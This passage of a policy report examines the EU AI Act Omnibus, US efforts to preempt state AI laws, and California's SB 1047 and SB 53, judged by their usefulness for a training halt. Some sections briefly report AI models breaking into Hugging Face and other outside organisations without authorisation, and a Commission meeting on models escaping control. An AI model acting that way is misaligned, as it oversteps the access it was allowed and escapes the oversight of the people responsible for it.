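Companies had wanted a much broader delay. In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European firms, including Airbus, ASML, Mercedes-Benz and the French AI developer Mistral, asked the Commission to "stop the clock" for two years on the duties for both high-risk systems and general-purpose models. Sweden's prime minister, Ulf Kristersson, had called for a pause in June. The Commission refused, and the duties on general-purpose models began on 2 August 2025 as planned. By November, France and Germany were asking for a one-year delay to the high-risk duties alone. The Commission proposed the Omnibus on 19 November.

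More than 120 civil society groups opposed the wider package that contained the AI Act changes, and called it the biggest rollback of digital rights in the EU's history. In January 2026, the EU's data protection authorities supported simplification in principle, but advised lawmakers to keep some duties that the Commission wanted to drop.

The Council settled its position on 13 March and Parliament on 26 March (Digital Policy Alert's *European Parliament passed Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation*). Negotiators hoped to finish in April, but Mondaq's *Digital Omnibus on AI* reports that they could not agree on how to treat AI built into products already covered by their own safety laws. They reached a deal early on 7 May. Parliament approved it on 16 June by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions (European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence*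 (2026)), and the Council approved it on 29 June. The law appeared in the Official Journal on 24 July (Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026)).

Parliament and the Council accepted the delay but rejected the plan to end it once the Commission decided that standards were ready. They kept only the final dates that the proposal had included as a fallback.

They also restored some of the requirements the Commission had tried to remove. Providers that judge their own system not to be high-risk must still register it, though with less information. Companies must still take steps to improve their staff's understanding of AI, whereas the Commission had wanted governments to encourage this instead. Providers of systems already on sale got four extra months to add machine-readable marks to AI-generated content, rather than the six the Commission had proposed.

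### What moved

| Part of the Act | Original date | Date after the Omnibus |
|---|---|---|
| Duties for stand-alone high-risk systems, such as recruitment tools | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| Duties for high-risk AI inside regulated products, such as lifts | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| Marking of AI-generated content, for systems already on sale | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2026 |
| National test schemes ("sandboxes") for new AI systems | 2 August 2026 | 2 August 2027 |
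| Duties on general-purpose models | 2 August 2025 | Unchanged |
| Commission's power to enforce those duties | 2 August 2026 | Unchanged |

For some products, the delay amounts to an exemption. The high-risk duties do not cover a system that went on sale before they start, unless its maker later changes the design significantly. According to Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, one lawfully sold unit is enough to exempt every later unit of the same type and model. A company that first sells a recruitment tool in November 2027 can therefore keep selling that version for years without meeting the requirements. Under the original dates, it would have had to meet them from the first sale. Systems intended for public authorities must still comply by August 2030.

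The Omnibus also made two changes that went beyond delay. It removed machinery from the products to which the high-risk requirements apply directly, and told the Commission to write equivalent requirements into the machinery rules by August 2028. It also weakened a duty in force since February 2025. Companies previously had to ensure, as far as they could, that staff who work with AI understood it well enough. Now they must "take measures to support" that understanding, but need not guarantee any particular level.

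### How far the missing standards justified the delay

The AI Act states its requirements for high-risk AI systems in general terms, such as an "appropriate" level of accuracy. A company that follows the harmonised standards is presumed to comply. The Commission asked the European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, to write these standards by April 2025. They missed the deadline, and in October 2025 they adopted emergency measures to publish the main standards by late 2026. Even on that schedule, the standards would have come after the duties took effect.

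The argument is strongest for biometric systems. A maker of facial recognition software may certify its own product if it follows harmonised standards. Without those standards, it has to use an outside certification body, and many countries had not yet approved any. In August 2026 the maker might therefore have had no legal way to put a new product on the market.

Most other stand-alone high-risk systems do not need outside certification. The maker of a recruitment tool, for example, checks its own compliance and could have done so from the Act's text alone, though with more legal risk and probably more legal help. For these systems, the late standards were a better reason to be lenient about honest mistakes in the first year or so than to postpone the duties for 16 months.

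The Commission had already kept a start date when guidance was late. The code of practice that explains the duties on general-purpose models was due in May 2025 and came out on 10 July, 23 days before those duties applied. The Commission did not postpone the duties, but companies had a year before it could fine them. It could have proposed the same arrangement for high-risk systems. Perhaps it thought that thousands of businesses would cope less well with a year of uncertainty than a few AI developers had.

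Because the dates are fixed, the duties will begin in December 2027 even if CEN and CENELEC deliver the standards late again, unless lawmakers pass another amendment. A halt law that left its technical details to standards committees, where industry experts do much of the drafting, could also be delayed by late standards.

### The frontier-model duties after the Omnibus

Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 makes 43 numbered amendments to the AI Act. None changes Articles 51 to 55, which define general-purpose models with systemic risk and set out their providers' duties. The amendments also leave unchanged Articles 88 to 94, which let the Commission demand documents, test models and order a recall, and Article 101, which sets the fines. A model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP is still presumed to pose systemic risk.

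In the chapter on general-purpose models, the Omnibus amended only one paragraph, on codes of practice. The Commission could previously give a code "general validity" across the EU through a formal act, but now it only publishes its opinion on whether the code is adequate. This matters little for the main developers. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) reports that Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI all signed the existing code voluntarily. Meta did not sign, so it has to show another way that it meets the Act's requirements.

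The Omnibus also restated the Commission's power to change the 10^25 threshold by itself. The power runs for five years from August 2024 and renews automatically unless Parliament or the Council objects. Either can revoke it at any time. A change takes effect only if neither objects within three months, a period they can extend to six.

The Commission could use the same power to raise the threshold. If it chose 10^26, a developer training a model with 5 x 10^25 FLOP would no longer have to notify the Commission, although the Commission could still designate that model individually. Parliament could block the change only with an absolute majority of its members, and the Council only with a qualified majority of governments. Raising the threshold would be a much easier way to narrow the frontier duties than passing another Omnibus, and would attract far less attention.

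The enforcement powers started on time. According to the law firm Sorainen, the Commission adopted detailed rules for using them on 20 July, including how it would get access to models for testing. Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) confirms that from 2 August the Commission could demand information, access models, order companies to reduce risks and impose fines. Models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply, a grace period that was in the original Act.

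The frontier duties therefore survived the companies' July 2025 letter, which directly asked for them to be suspended, and then a full round of amendments. No American rule had done as well by then. But the duties may have survived partly because few European businesses had to pay to comply with them. Airbus and Mercedes-Benz build or buy high-risk systems, while most models above 10^25 FLOP come from American and Chinese companies. European companies would probably lobby much harder against a limit as low as the one in MIRI's draft.

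### New bans and a stronger AI Office

The Omnibus also made the Act stricter in places. Its bans on AI systems that make child sexual abuse material or non-consensual intimate images took effect on 2 December 2026. Agence Europe's *European Parliament gives final green light to simplification of EU rules* links the second ban to the scandal over Grok, a chatbot people had used to undress women in photographs. A company breaks the ban if it sells a system for this purpose, or if the system can foreseeably do it and lacks reasonable safeguards. Developers may still build the underlying capability. A ban on superintelligence would have to prohibit building the capability, because the capability itself is the danger.

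The other addition expanded the powers of the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces the rules on general-purpose models. The Omnibus gave the office sole charge of AI products whose maker, or another company in the same group, also developed the underlying model. The office supervises ChatGPT, for example, while national authorities supervise an airline's chatbot built on an OpenAI model. The office also took over AI systems inside very large online platforms and search engines.

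For these products, the AI Office can now enter a company's premises in the EU, copy records, question staff and seal rooms during an inspection, with help from the police if the company resists. It can fine companies that break the rules, and add daily penalties of up to 5% of average daily turnover until they obey an order. For a company with annual turnover of €36.5 billion, the maximum would be €5 million a day. If a company under investigation promises to change something, the AI Office can make the promise binding and fine the company for breaking it.

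National governments had insisted on some limits. Agence Europe's *Second compromise on revision of AI Act* reports that the Council let companies decline to answer a "simple request" for information, but they can be fined for a misleading answer. Both provisions are in the final law. To make an answer compulsory, the AI Office must issue a formal decision, which the company can challenge in court.

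A halt would need inspectors with a right of entry, and no other AI law had created them by mid-2026. But the new inspection power covers AI systems, meaning finished products, and applies only to premises in the EU, so it doesn't reach a training cluster in Texas. The AI Office may use what it learns only to enforce the AI Act, so it could not simply pass its findings to a body overseeing a halt.

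### What the AI Office has done since August

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, three weeks after its powers began. Mätzler writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that providers of models with systemic risk got extra questions about their duties to test models and reduce risks. Mätzler's firm, which represents such providers in the EU, had found the office very cooperative until then.

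The requests came a month after OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face. In a separate incident, an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. On 11 September a Commission spokesman, Thomas Regnier, told reporters that the Act was "not just a set of rules on paper anymore", and that in extreme cases "we can also restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models". Cornelißen (2026) notes in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* that the Commission had not previously mentioned a recall publicly in connection with specific incidents.

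The Commission then called a special meeting of its scientific advisers on 9 October about models escaping control (European Commission's *AI Scientific Panel*). Five days later, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the Commission was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic. Both companies had handed over documents voluntarily. The AI Office found these insufficient and sent requests for information, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026). Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technological sovereignty, said the requests dealt with security, outside evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models.

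By early December the Commission had not fined anyone or recalled a model. *EU Readies First AI Act Cases Against OpenAI and Anthropic* (Faisal, 2026) relays a Bloomberg report that formal proceedings could open in December or January.

These cases may decide whether the Act covers what happens inside a laboratory. *AI must remain under human direction* (Constantin, 2026) reports that lawyers argue the Act's research exemption covers testing. The Act's wording gives them some support, but the Commission's 2025 guidelines count everything from the start of the main training run as part of one model's life. If a company also sells the model, its duty to manage risks would therefore cover internal tests as well. The guidelines do not bind the courts, and the question could take years to settle.

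A win for the Commission would matter more for a halt than anything in the Omnibus. European officials could then examine how a company trains and tests a model before its release, but only if the company intended to sell it in the EU. They would still have no power to forbid the training.

Staffing limits what the AI Office can do in the meantime. According to Soares, it has 145 staff, of whom 34 work on regulation and compliance and 38 on AI safety. The Commission has asked for 38 more staff in the 2027 budget. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites the think tank Pour Demain's recommendation that at least 160 people supervise general-purpose models by 2030. Even if all 38 recruits joined the compliance and safety teams, those teams would have only 110 people in total. The Omnibus requires the EU to give the AI Office "adequate resources", but leaves the amount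 to the normal budget process.

### Whether one amendment makes the next easier

Critics of the Omnibus can accept all this and still think it set a bad precedent. Until 2026, companies preparing for the AI Act had to assume that its dates were fixed. Now they know that enough pressure can move them, and those that prepared early have spent money for nothing. If many businesses wait for the next delay, they will again be unready when the date arrives, and the Commission will have a reason to propose another.

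If a second amendment took 250 days, the Commission would have to propose it by about the end of March 2027 to move the December 2027 date again. A proposal before then would be good evidence for the critics' view.

Other efforts to reopen the Act are under way. In December 2025 the Commission proposed taking medical devices out of the directly regulated group, as the Omnibus later did with machinery. Alongside the Omnibus, the Commission also announced a "Digital Fitness Check" of all the EU's digital laws, which could lead to changes in any part of the Act. The Act also requires a general review by August 2029. The medical device proposal, like most of the Omnibus, concerns the overlap between the AI Act and older product laws. Frontier models have no such overlap, because no older EU law regulates them.

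Lawmakers also used the same amendment to add rules that were not in the 2024 Act, banning two kinds of AI system and giving officials the right to enter company offices. Supporters of building on existing law could cite this precedent and ask for the next amendment to cover models that companies use only in-house, or to require permission for the largest training runs. The Commission would have to propose it, however, and most of its recent AI proposals have aimed to reduce burdens.

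The frontier duties are more likely to fail through weak enforcement than repeal. Most of the companies they affect are American, and the Trump administration has objected strongly to European action against such companies. When the Commission announced an €890 million fine for Google under a different law, Trump warned that the EU would pay "a very big price", according to Soares. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, a group that had urged the Commission to use its new powers early, told Soares that the first three to six months would probably "set the tone for years".

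Only the Commission can enforce the duties on general-purpose models. Its scientific advisers can formally warn it about a dangerous model, but they cannot make it act. If the Commission enforced the duties slowly to avoid a trade dispute, national regulators could not bring the cases themselves. The duties would remain unchanged in law despite the slow enforcement, much as the chip quotas stayed in the Code of Federal Regulations.

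## Federal attempts to override state AI laws

The EU regulates frontier models through one regulation for 27 countries, whereas the only US statutes on frontier safety are state laws. Since 2025, Republicans in Congress and the Trump administration have tried to override state AI laws through a budget bill, a defence bill, an executive order and the courts. By early December 2026, none of these attempts had removed a frontier safety law. Colorado's own legislature replaced the state's broader law on discrimination by AI.

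### The moratorium in the 2025 budget bill

On 22 May 2025 the House of Representatives passed Trump's main tax and spending bill by 215 votes to 214. One clause would have barred states and cities for ten years from enforcing almost any law that regulated AI models or systems, and it offered no federal rules to replace those laws. Under that clause, California, New York and Illinois could have passed their frontier safety laws but not enforced them until 2035.

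Supporters of a ban on state AI laws put it in a budget bill because the Senate can pass one by simple majority, using a procedure called reconciliation. But everything in such a bill must have a real effect on federal spending or revenue, and a ban on state laws has none. Senator Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chairs the Commerce Committee, therefore rewrote the ban as a condition on broadband grants. A state that wanted the money would have had to pause its AI laws.

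This satisfied the Senate's rules, but too few senators supported the provision. Governors and attorneys general from both parties objected. Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, wanted to protect laws on children's safety and her state's law against AI imitations of musicians. She and Cruz agreed on a five-year version with exceptions. Bullock (2025), in *Legal Obstacles to Implementation of the AI Executive Order*, notes that the last revision tried to exempt laws on child online safety. Blackburn soon abandoned the deal, and on 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the provision.

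The vote is good evidence that the moratorium had lost its majority, but the 99 votes for removal exaggerate the opposition, because Cruz and other supporters also voted to remove it once the deal had collapsed. Republican leaders tried again to override state AI laws within five months.

### The defence bill

Quinlan (2025) reported in *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws* that Republicans were again circulating language in November 2025 to stop states from enforcing their AI laws. Trump publicly asked for one federal standard, and Steve Scalise, the House majority leader, considered adding such a measure to the annual defence authorisation bill. Congress has passed that bill every year for more than six decades, so members often attach measures to it that would fail on their own.

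A defence bill usually needs 60 votes in the Senate, so preemption needed support from some Democrats. Several prominent Republicans also opposed preemption, and 36 attorneys general signed a letter against it. House leaders left preemption out of the bill's final text in early December, so neither chamber voted on it.

### Executive Order 14365

Trump signed Executive Order 14365 on 11 December 2025. It was almost identical in substance to a draft leaked in November, which had criticised California's SB 53 by name and dismissed the "purely speculative suspicion" that AI might pose a catastrophic risk. The final order dropped both passages and criticised only Colorado's law. Bullock thought this lowered the chance of an attack on SB 53 from "virtually certain" to "merely probable".

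The order gave several agencies work to do:

- The Attorney General was to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court.
- The Commerce Department was to publish a list of "onerous" state laws by 11 March 2026.
- Commerce was to withhold some broadband money from states on the list, and other agencies were to look for grants they could withhold.
- The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair and deceptive business practices, was to explain when its own statute overrides state AI laws.
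- The Federal Communications Commission was to consider a national reporting standard for AI that would displace conflicting state ones.

Much of this depended on the Commerce list. Baker Botts' *March 2026 federal deadlines that will reshape the AI regulatory landscape* describes Commerce first picking out laws and then referring them to the task force. The broadband penalty applied only to states on the list, and the Federal Communications Commission had 90 days after Commerce published the list to begin.

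Commerce missed the deadline, and Axios' *Trump's missed AI deadlines* (2026) found in late April that the list, the broadband conditions and the FTC's statement were all more than a month overdue. The 90 days agencies were given may have been too little time to produce novel legal positions that could survive in court. The Justice Department completed its task more easily, as the Attorney General created the task force on 9 January with a short memo, *Artificial Intelligence Litigation Task Force* (2026).

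Bullock expected the funding threat to sway states more than the lawsuits would. Congress created the $42.45 billion broadband programme in 2021, and more than $21 billion of it may be left over for purposes other than building networks. A small rural state might give up an AI bill to keep its share. California and New York, which have two of the three frontier safety laws, can more easily afford to lose the money, so the threat was weakest against the laws that matter most for a halt.

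Trump's attempt to block state AI laws doesn't seem to have stopped many state legislators. States enacted 145 AI-related laws in 2025, according to a count reported by S&P Global. In 2026 they introduced more AI bills than the year before, and by mid-June the White House had given no sign of withholding money from any state, according to ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026).

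### Why the order could not override state law by itself

Only the Constitution, federal statutes and treaties rank above state law, and an executive order is none of these. The Supreme Court applied this rule strictly in *Medellín v. Texas* in 2008. President George W. Bush had told state courts to comply with an international court's ruling about Mexican prisoners on death row. Texas refused, and the Court sided with the state because the treaties behind the ruling did not bind state courts on their own and Congress had passed no statute making them binding.

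The case also points to a legal risk for a halt. If a president made an agreement with China without going to Congress, a state that wanted to keep its data centres running might have a good argument for ignoring it.

Agencies need authority from Congress to override state law, and none has clear authority over AI models. The FTC tried to base its authority on the old ban on deceptive business practices. Its theory is that a state law forcing a model to change a truthful answer forces the company to deceive its customers. On 1 July the commission voted 2 to 0 to seek comments on a policy statement. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026), the statement would treat a law like Colorado's as "impliedly preempted" wherever it conflicts with federal regulation.

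The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, replied that the commission has no power to preempt state law. Even a final policy statement would only explain how the agency interprets its statute, and judges could interpret it differently. Colorado had also repealed the law at the centre of the proposal before it was issued, as Sequeira (2026) points out in *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology*. The theory would be even harder to use against SB 53, because publishing a safety plan does not change any model's answers.

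### How strong the interstate-commerce argument is

The administration's other main argument relies on the dormant commerce clause and doesn't need a federal AI rule. The Constitution gives Congress power over interstate commerce, and courts have inferred that states may not burden this commerce too heavily even when Congress has done nothing. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz used this argument against state AI laws in September 2025, and Trump's order directed the task force to do the same.

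Bullock thinks the argument would probably fail against the frontier laws. In *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), pork producers challenged California's ban on selling meat from pigs kept in very small spaces. Nearly all the pork sold in California came from other states, but the Supreme Court upheld the ban. Bullock reads the majority as saying that a state generally breaks the rule only by deliberately favouring its own businesses over outsiders. California's frontier law hardly favours Californian businesses that way, because many of the companies it burdens have their headquarters there.

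Critics of state AI laws prefer an older case, *Pike v. Bruce Church* (1970). Arizona had required a grower to pack its cantaloupes inside the state, mainly to improve the reputation of Arizona fruit. The court struck down the requirement because the burden on commerce was "clearly excessive" compared with the local benefit. Andreessen Horowitz makes the same argument against laws like New York's RAISE Act, whose safety benefits it considers unlikely. A judge who accepted this argument would have to overrule the legislature on whether a safety law improves safety. In *Pike*, the court distinguished cantaloupe packing from safety regulation, where courts have long respected local rules.

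The argument is weak against disclosure laws, but it could become a serious problem for a halt that relied on states. Four of the nine justices in the pork case would have let the producers try to prove an excessive burden, so a very expensive state law would face more risk than a cheap one. SB 53 costs developers little because it mostly requires documents that the leading ones were already writing. A state ban on training large models could cost the same companies billions of dollars. Its safety benefit might be enormous, but the state would have to defend that claim in court.

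### The cases in Colorado and Minnesota

The federal government first challenged a state AI law in court by joining a lawsuit brought by xAI, Elon Musk's company. xAI had sued on 9 April 2026 to block Colorado's AI Act, which was due to take effect on 30 June. The company claimed, among other things, that the act violated free speech and burdened interstate commerce, according to Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act*.

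The Justice Department joined xAI's challenge to Colorado's AI law on 24 April. Its complaint argued that the law violated equal protection because it exempted discrimination meant to increase diversity or make up for past injustice. Trump's order had named two other grounds, and the complaint relied on neither. Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026) could not establish whether the task force was responsible for the filing, but Barnes & Thornburg's *DOJ intervenes in lawsuit challenging Colorado's algorithmic discrimination law* notes that the complaint quotes the order.

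Arguing equal protection made it easy for the government to join the case. The judge allowed it in the same day, explaining that the Civil Rights Act of 1964 gives the government an unconditional right to join important equal protection cases. The frontier safety laws don't distinguish between groups of people, so the government would have to challenge them another way.

No judge has decided whether Colorado's act was constitutional. Three days after the government joined, the court approved an agreement that froze the case and barred the state from enforcing the act against anyone or starting an investigation. The agreement also covers any replacement passed in the same session, and it lasts until 14 days after the court rules on a motion that xAI doesn't have to file until Colorado has finished its detailed rules. By mid-November, the docket in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's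 *xAI v. Weiser* showed no such motion.

On 14 May Governor Jared Polis signed a milder replacement based on giving people notice. The lawsuit may have hurried the legislature, but Colorado politicians had been arguing about the act since 2024 and had already postponed it. The federal government can fairly count the freeze as a success. It came 18 days after xAI's complaint, without a ruling on the act itself, mainly because Colorado did not want to defend an act it was about to rewrite.

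Minnesota did want to defend its law, which banned "nudification" tools that turn ordinary photographs of people into realistic nude images, with penalties of $500,000 for each violation. xAI sued on free speech grounds on 27 July, five days before the ban took effect, and the Justice Department filed in support of the company in August (Constantin, 2026, *DOJ backs xAI in fight over Minnesota nudify ban*). The filing is hard to reconcile with the White House's earlier assurance that it would not target state laws protecting consumers and children.

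On 4 September, the judge refused to block the ban. AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison* explains that xAI had waited nearly three months to sue and had not shown that it would suffer irreparable harm. According to Law360's *Musk's XAI Can't Block Minn. Ban On Image 'Nudification'*, the judge found that the balance "weighs heavily in favor of the state". The judge did not decide the free speech question, and xAI appealed the same day.

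Neither case tested a frontier safety law or the interstate-commerce argument. The results suggest that a federal lawsuit works best against a state that already doubts its own law.

### Bills that offer federal duties in exchange

The 2025 defeats gave supporters of preemption a reason to offer something in return. On 20 March 2026 the White House sent Congress a four-page list of recommendations for the single national standard that Trump wanted. On 4 June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, published their own, much more detailed proposal, the 269-page draft of the Great American AI Act.

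The draft would override state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models for three years. States could still regulate how people use AI. In exchange, developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue would have to publish plans for managing catastrophic risk, defined as a foreseeable and material risk of more than 50 deaths or injuries or $1 billion in damage. The draft also includes outside audits and fines of up to $1 million a day. According to Roll Call, the plans would have to cover models that a company uses only internally, including the chance that a model escapes oversight. The EU Act handles such internal use poorly.

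Kelley (2026) reports in *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years* that another provision would write existing federal programmes into statute. A later president could then no longer end them just by signing an order.

Safety groups still opposed the draft. Americans for Responsible Innovation ran advertisements against it in Trahan's state, and senior members of both parties criticised it. If the computation needed for a given ability keeps falling threefold a year, it would fall 27-fold over the three years in which states could not lower their thresholds to keep up.

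Obernolte and Trahan introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act, in July. It would stop states from placing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in risk transparency, outside auditing and incident reporting. It would not affect general laws, protections for minors, rules for companies that merely use AI, or states' own purchasing.

In the Senate, Cruz worked on a separate safety bill with Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat, but they had stopped making progress by late September. Cruz told Everett and Gold that the two parties had not agreed on the bill and that a committee vote would have to wait until after the November election (*Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*, 2026).

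After the election gave Democrats control of the House from January 2027, the proposals became more favorable to states. On 19 November Trahan published an outline that called for "floor preemption", in which federal law sets a minimum. Federal law would replace only weaker state laws, and states could keep or pass more protective ones. In the same month Democrats Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs and Utah Republican Celeste Maloy put forward a proposal that would also keep stronger state laws.

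In less than six months, then, Trahan had moved from overriding every state law on model development to overriding only the weaker ones. The difference would be very large for a state that wanted to go beyond disclosure:

| Proposal | State laws it would override | Could a state enforce a ban on large training runs? |
|---|---|---|
| House budget bill, May 2025 | Almost all laws regulating AI models or systems, for ten years | No |
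| Obernolte-Trahan draft, June 2026 | Laws specifically regulating model development, for three years | No |
| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | New duties on developers in three areas | Probably |
| Trahan's outline, November 2026 | Laws less protective than the federal one | Yes |

Judging by the wording of the FRONTIER Act, a ban on training seems to fall outside its three areas, because it is not a rule about transparency, auditing or incident reports. The sponsors may not have intended this, and companies would certainly argue for a broader reading.

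### Where things stood in December 2026

No preemption bill had become law by the end of November. Congress normally finishes its annual defence bill in December, so supporters of preemption may have one more chance to attach a clause to it before the new House meets. As in 2025, they would need Democratic votes in the Senate, and Democrats now have good reason to wait for January.

After that, a Democratic House can refuse to pass the broad preemption that Trump wants, and Trump can veto a federal minimum standard that leaves stricter state laws in place. The state laws are therefore probably safer from Congress for the next two years than they were in 2025. The administration can still sue states or withhold grants from them, and it could win the Colorado or Minnesota case.

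In September a bipartisan group of 26 attorneys general asked Congress to regulate AI immediately, after several companies' models had broken into outside systems. The Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Calls on Congress to Protect Americans with Comprehensive Framework* (2026) lists federal oversight of safety testing among their demands. They also want states to keep the ability to oversee the industry.

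### Would one federal law serve a halt better than many state laws?

A halt would almost certainly need a federal law in the end. The Constitution bars states from making treaties, and they cannot control exports or send inspectors into other states. If California banned large training runs, a company could train its models in Texas.

A large state has some power over companies elsewhere, because few of them want to give up its market. Representatives Evans and Langworthy complained in a letter, described by S&P Global, that the RAISE Act makes New York a "de facto national regulator". But this power depends on the company wanting to sell its model there, and a developer could use a superintelligent system entirely in-house, where it would be just as dangerous.

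State bans would also have to stay in force nearly everywhere, because a company could train in any state that lifted its ban, provided it could build or rent a data centre there. Suppose all 50 states banned large training runs, and each had a 99% chance of keeping its ban in any given year. If the states decided independently, the chance that all 50 bans would last one year would be about 61%, and the chance that they would all last ten years would be less than 1%.

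Congress could override all state AI laws with a single statute. In 1996 it took away some states' power to refuse unfair share offerings in much this way. Either its own state's legislature or Congress can undo a state law, while only Congress and the president can undo a federal one. Supporters of a federal law can therefore reasonably argue that having many different state laws gives a false sense of security.

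The case for having many state laws is much stronger when the laws require developers to disclose information. According to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), the three frontier laws all cover safety plans, transparency and incident reports. If two states repealed theirs, developers would therefore still have to publish much the same material under the third. If each law had a 10% chance of repeal every year, the chance that at least one of the three would last ten years would be 72%, compared with 35% for a single law. A further 5% yearly chance that Congress overrides all three would reduce the 72% to 43%. These odds are invented, but they show why preemption is a greater threat to the state laws than repeal in any one state.

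States have also acted faster than Congress, passing three frontier safety laws while Congress passed none. The House moratorium would have made all three unenforceable. Each state also has its own attorney general. A president can tell the Justice Department not to enforce a federal law, as Trump did with the TikTok ban, but has no such authority over state officials in California or New York.

The worst outcome for a halt would be a federal law that overrode state AI laws and later had its own safety duties repealed. Airline regulation provides a precedent. In 1978 Congress passed a statute to end federal control of air fares and forbid states to regulate them. The federal controls ended in the 1980s, but the ban on state controls is still in force. A later Congress could leave AI in the same position by repealing the federal safety duties and keeping the preemption clause. Companies would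 then have no reporting duties, and the states could not restore them.

The Senate's normal 60-vote rule would make a full repeal difficult, but Congress could still weaken a halt without 60 votes. The 2025 moratorium got as far as it did because Cruz had attached it to spending, so it needed only a simple majority. A future majority might use the same procedure to cut funding for the agency that enforces a halt. It would probably have more trouble repealing the ban itself that way, because a ban on training has little direct effect on the budget.

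Congress could reduce these risks and still pass a national law. Under the June draft, Roll Call reports, state attorneys general would keep the authority to enforce the new federal standards, which is a useful safeguard. During a halt, they could challenge an illegal training run in court even if the president had told federal lawyers to ignore it. A law could also make its preemption clause expire whenever the federal duties lapse or the government stops enforcing them.

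A federal floor is the best proposal so far for anyone who wants a halt. The federal minimum wage is a floor of this kind. Congress has not raised it since 2009, and many states have set higher minimums, which would still apply if Congress repealed the federal one. A floor for AI would likewise leave state reporting laws in place if a later Congress weakened the federal law, though it could not make state training bans apply nationwide.

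Telling which of two AI laws is more protective is much harder than telling which of two wages is higher. A state might require audits of a few very large developers, while federal law might require only reports, but from many more companies. Broadband Breakfast asks who would decide such cases, and companies would have an incentive to take every doubtful one to court. Limits on training would cause fewer disputes, because a state ban on training above 10^24 FLOP is plainly stricter than a federal ban above 10^25.

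## Whether state frontier AI laws held under pressure

State legislatures passed more frontier AI laws while the federal government was trying to override them. California's law has applied since January 2026, and New York's and Illinois's will apply from January 2027. Illinois also requires independent audits, which lawmakers in the other two states had dropped. Colorado repealed its broader AI law before it took effect.

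None of the three frontier laws lets officials stop a company from training or releasing a dangerous model. Earlier versions in California and New York came closer to giving officials that power, but governors and legislators removed those provisions.

### California's two bills

The first drafts of SB 1047 were stricter than the bill that Governor Newsom vetoed. One draft would have required developers to decide, before training a model, whether they could rule out dangerous abilities in it. Those who could not would have needed a way to shut the model down quickly. Lawmakers also planned a new state office, the Frontier Model Division, to help set safety standards.

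Anthropic's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), a July letter to an Assembly committee, offered the company's support for the bill if lawmakers dropped the planned office and mostly barred the state from suing over poor safety practices that had not yet caused harm. Anthropic argued that the field was too young for officials to know which precautions work. The company had found many ambiguities in its own safety policy when it first applied the policy to a product launch.

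Lawmakers agreed to much of this in August. They replaced the office with a smaller board and dropped criminal penalties for perjury, and Senator Wiener said they had "addressed core concerns from industry leaders", according to Campus Technology's *California AI Regulation Bill Advances to Assembly Vote with Key Amendments* (2024). They also limited the main fines to violations that caused harm or imminently threatened it. Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California’s AI safety bill* calls the narrowing of the attorney general's powers the most significant change and says Anthropic requested it.

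The bill that passed, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), still contained several things a halt could have used:

- Before training a covered model, a developer would have needed the ability to shut everything down promptly, including the training run itself.
- A developer could not have released a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, such as mass casualties from a biological weapon. It could not have used such a model in-house either, except for training and testing.
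- Operators of very large computing clusters would have had to identify customers who rented enough computing power to train a covered model, and be able to cut them off.
- Independent auditors would have checked developers every year from 2026.
- A state agency would have updated the compute threshold every year from 2027.

The state still could not have forbidden a training run in advance. Each developer would have written its own conditions for a shutdown, although the attorney general could have asked a court for an order against a company that broke the law.

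Anthropic had also asked lawmakers to delete the checks on cloud customers, saying they duplicated "existing federal requirements". The nearest federal measure was a proposed Commerce Department rule on foreign cloud customers, which the department never finalized. Lawmakers kept the checks, but the governor vetoed the bill.

Newsom's *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024) agreed that California could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting. But he wanted rules based on evidence, and complained that the bill applied strict standards to even the most basic functions of a large system. By then 165 companies and organisations had registered their opposition, according to *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line* (San Francisco Public Press).

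Wiener based the successor, SB 53, on the advice of a working group that Newsom set up after the veto. The bill was at its strongest in July 2025. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025) describes amendments that added independent audits from 2030 and required developers to disclose whether they could shut down a model, though they no longer had to be able to.

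Lawmakers then weakened the bill in August and again on 5 September. The California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025) lists 13 changes. Lawmakers removed the audits, cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million, and raised the revenue at which the main duties apply from $100 million to $500 million. They also ended the attorney general's power to redefine which developers the law covers. Instead, the state's Department of Technology advises the legislature each year, so the law is hard to update.

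Another change narrowed incident reporting, so a company whose model weights are stolen must now tell the state only if somebody is injured or killed, according to the San Francisco Public Press. Inspectors enforcing a halt would need to know about any theft immediately, because the thieves could keep training the model somewhere else.

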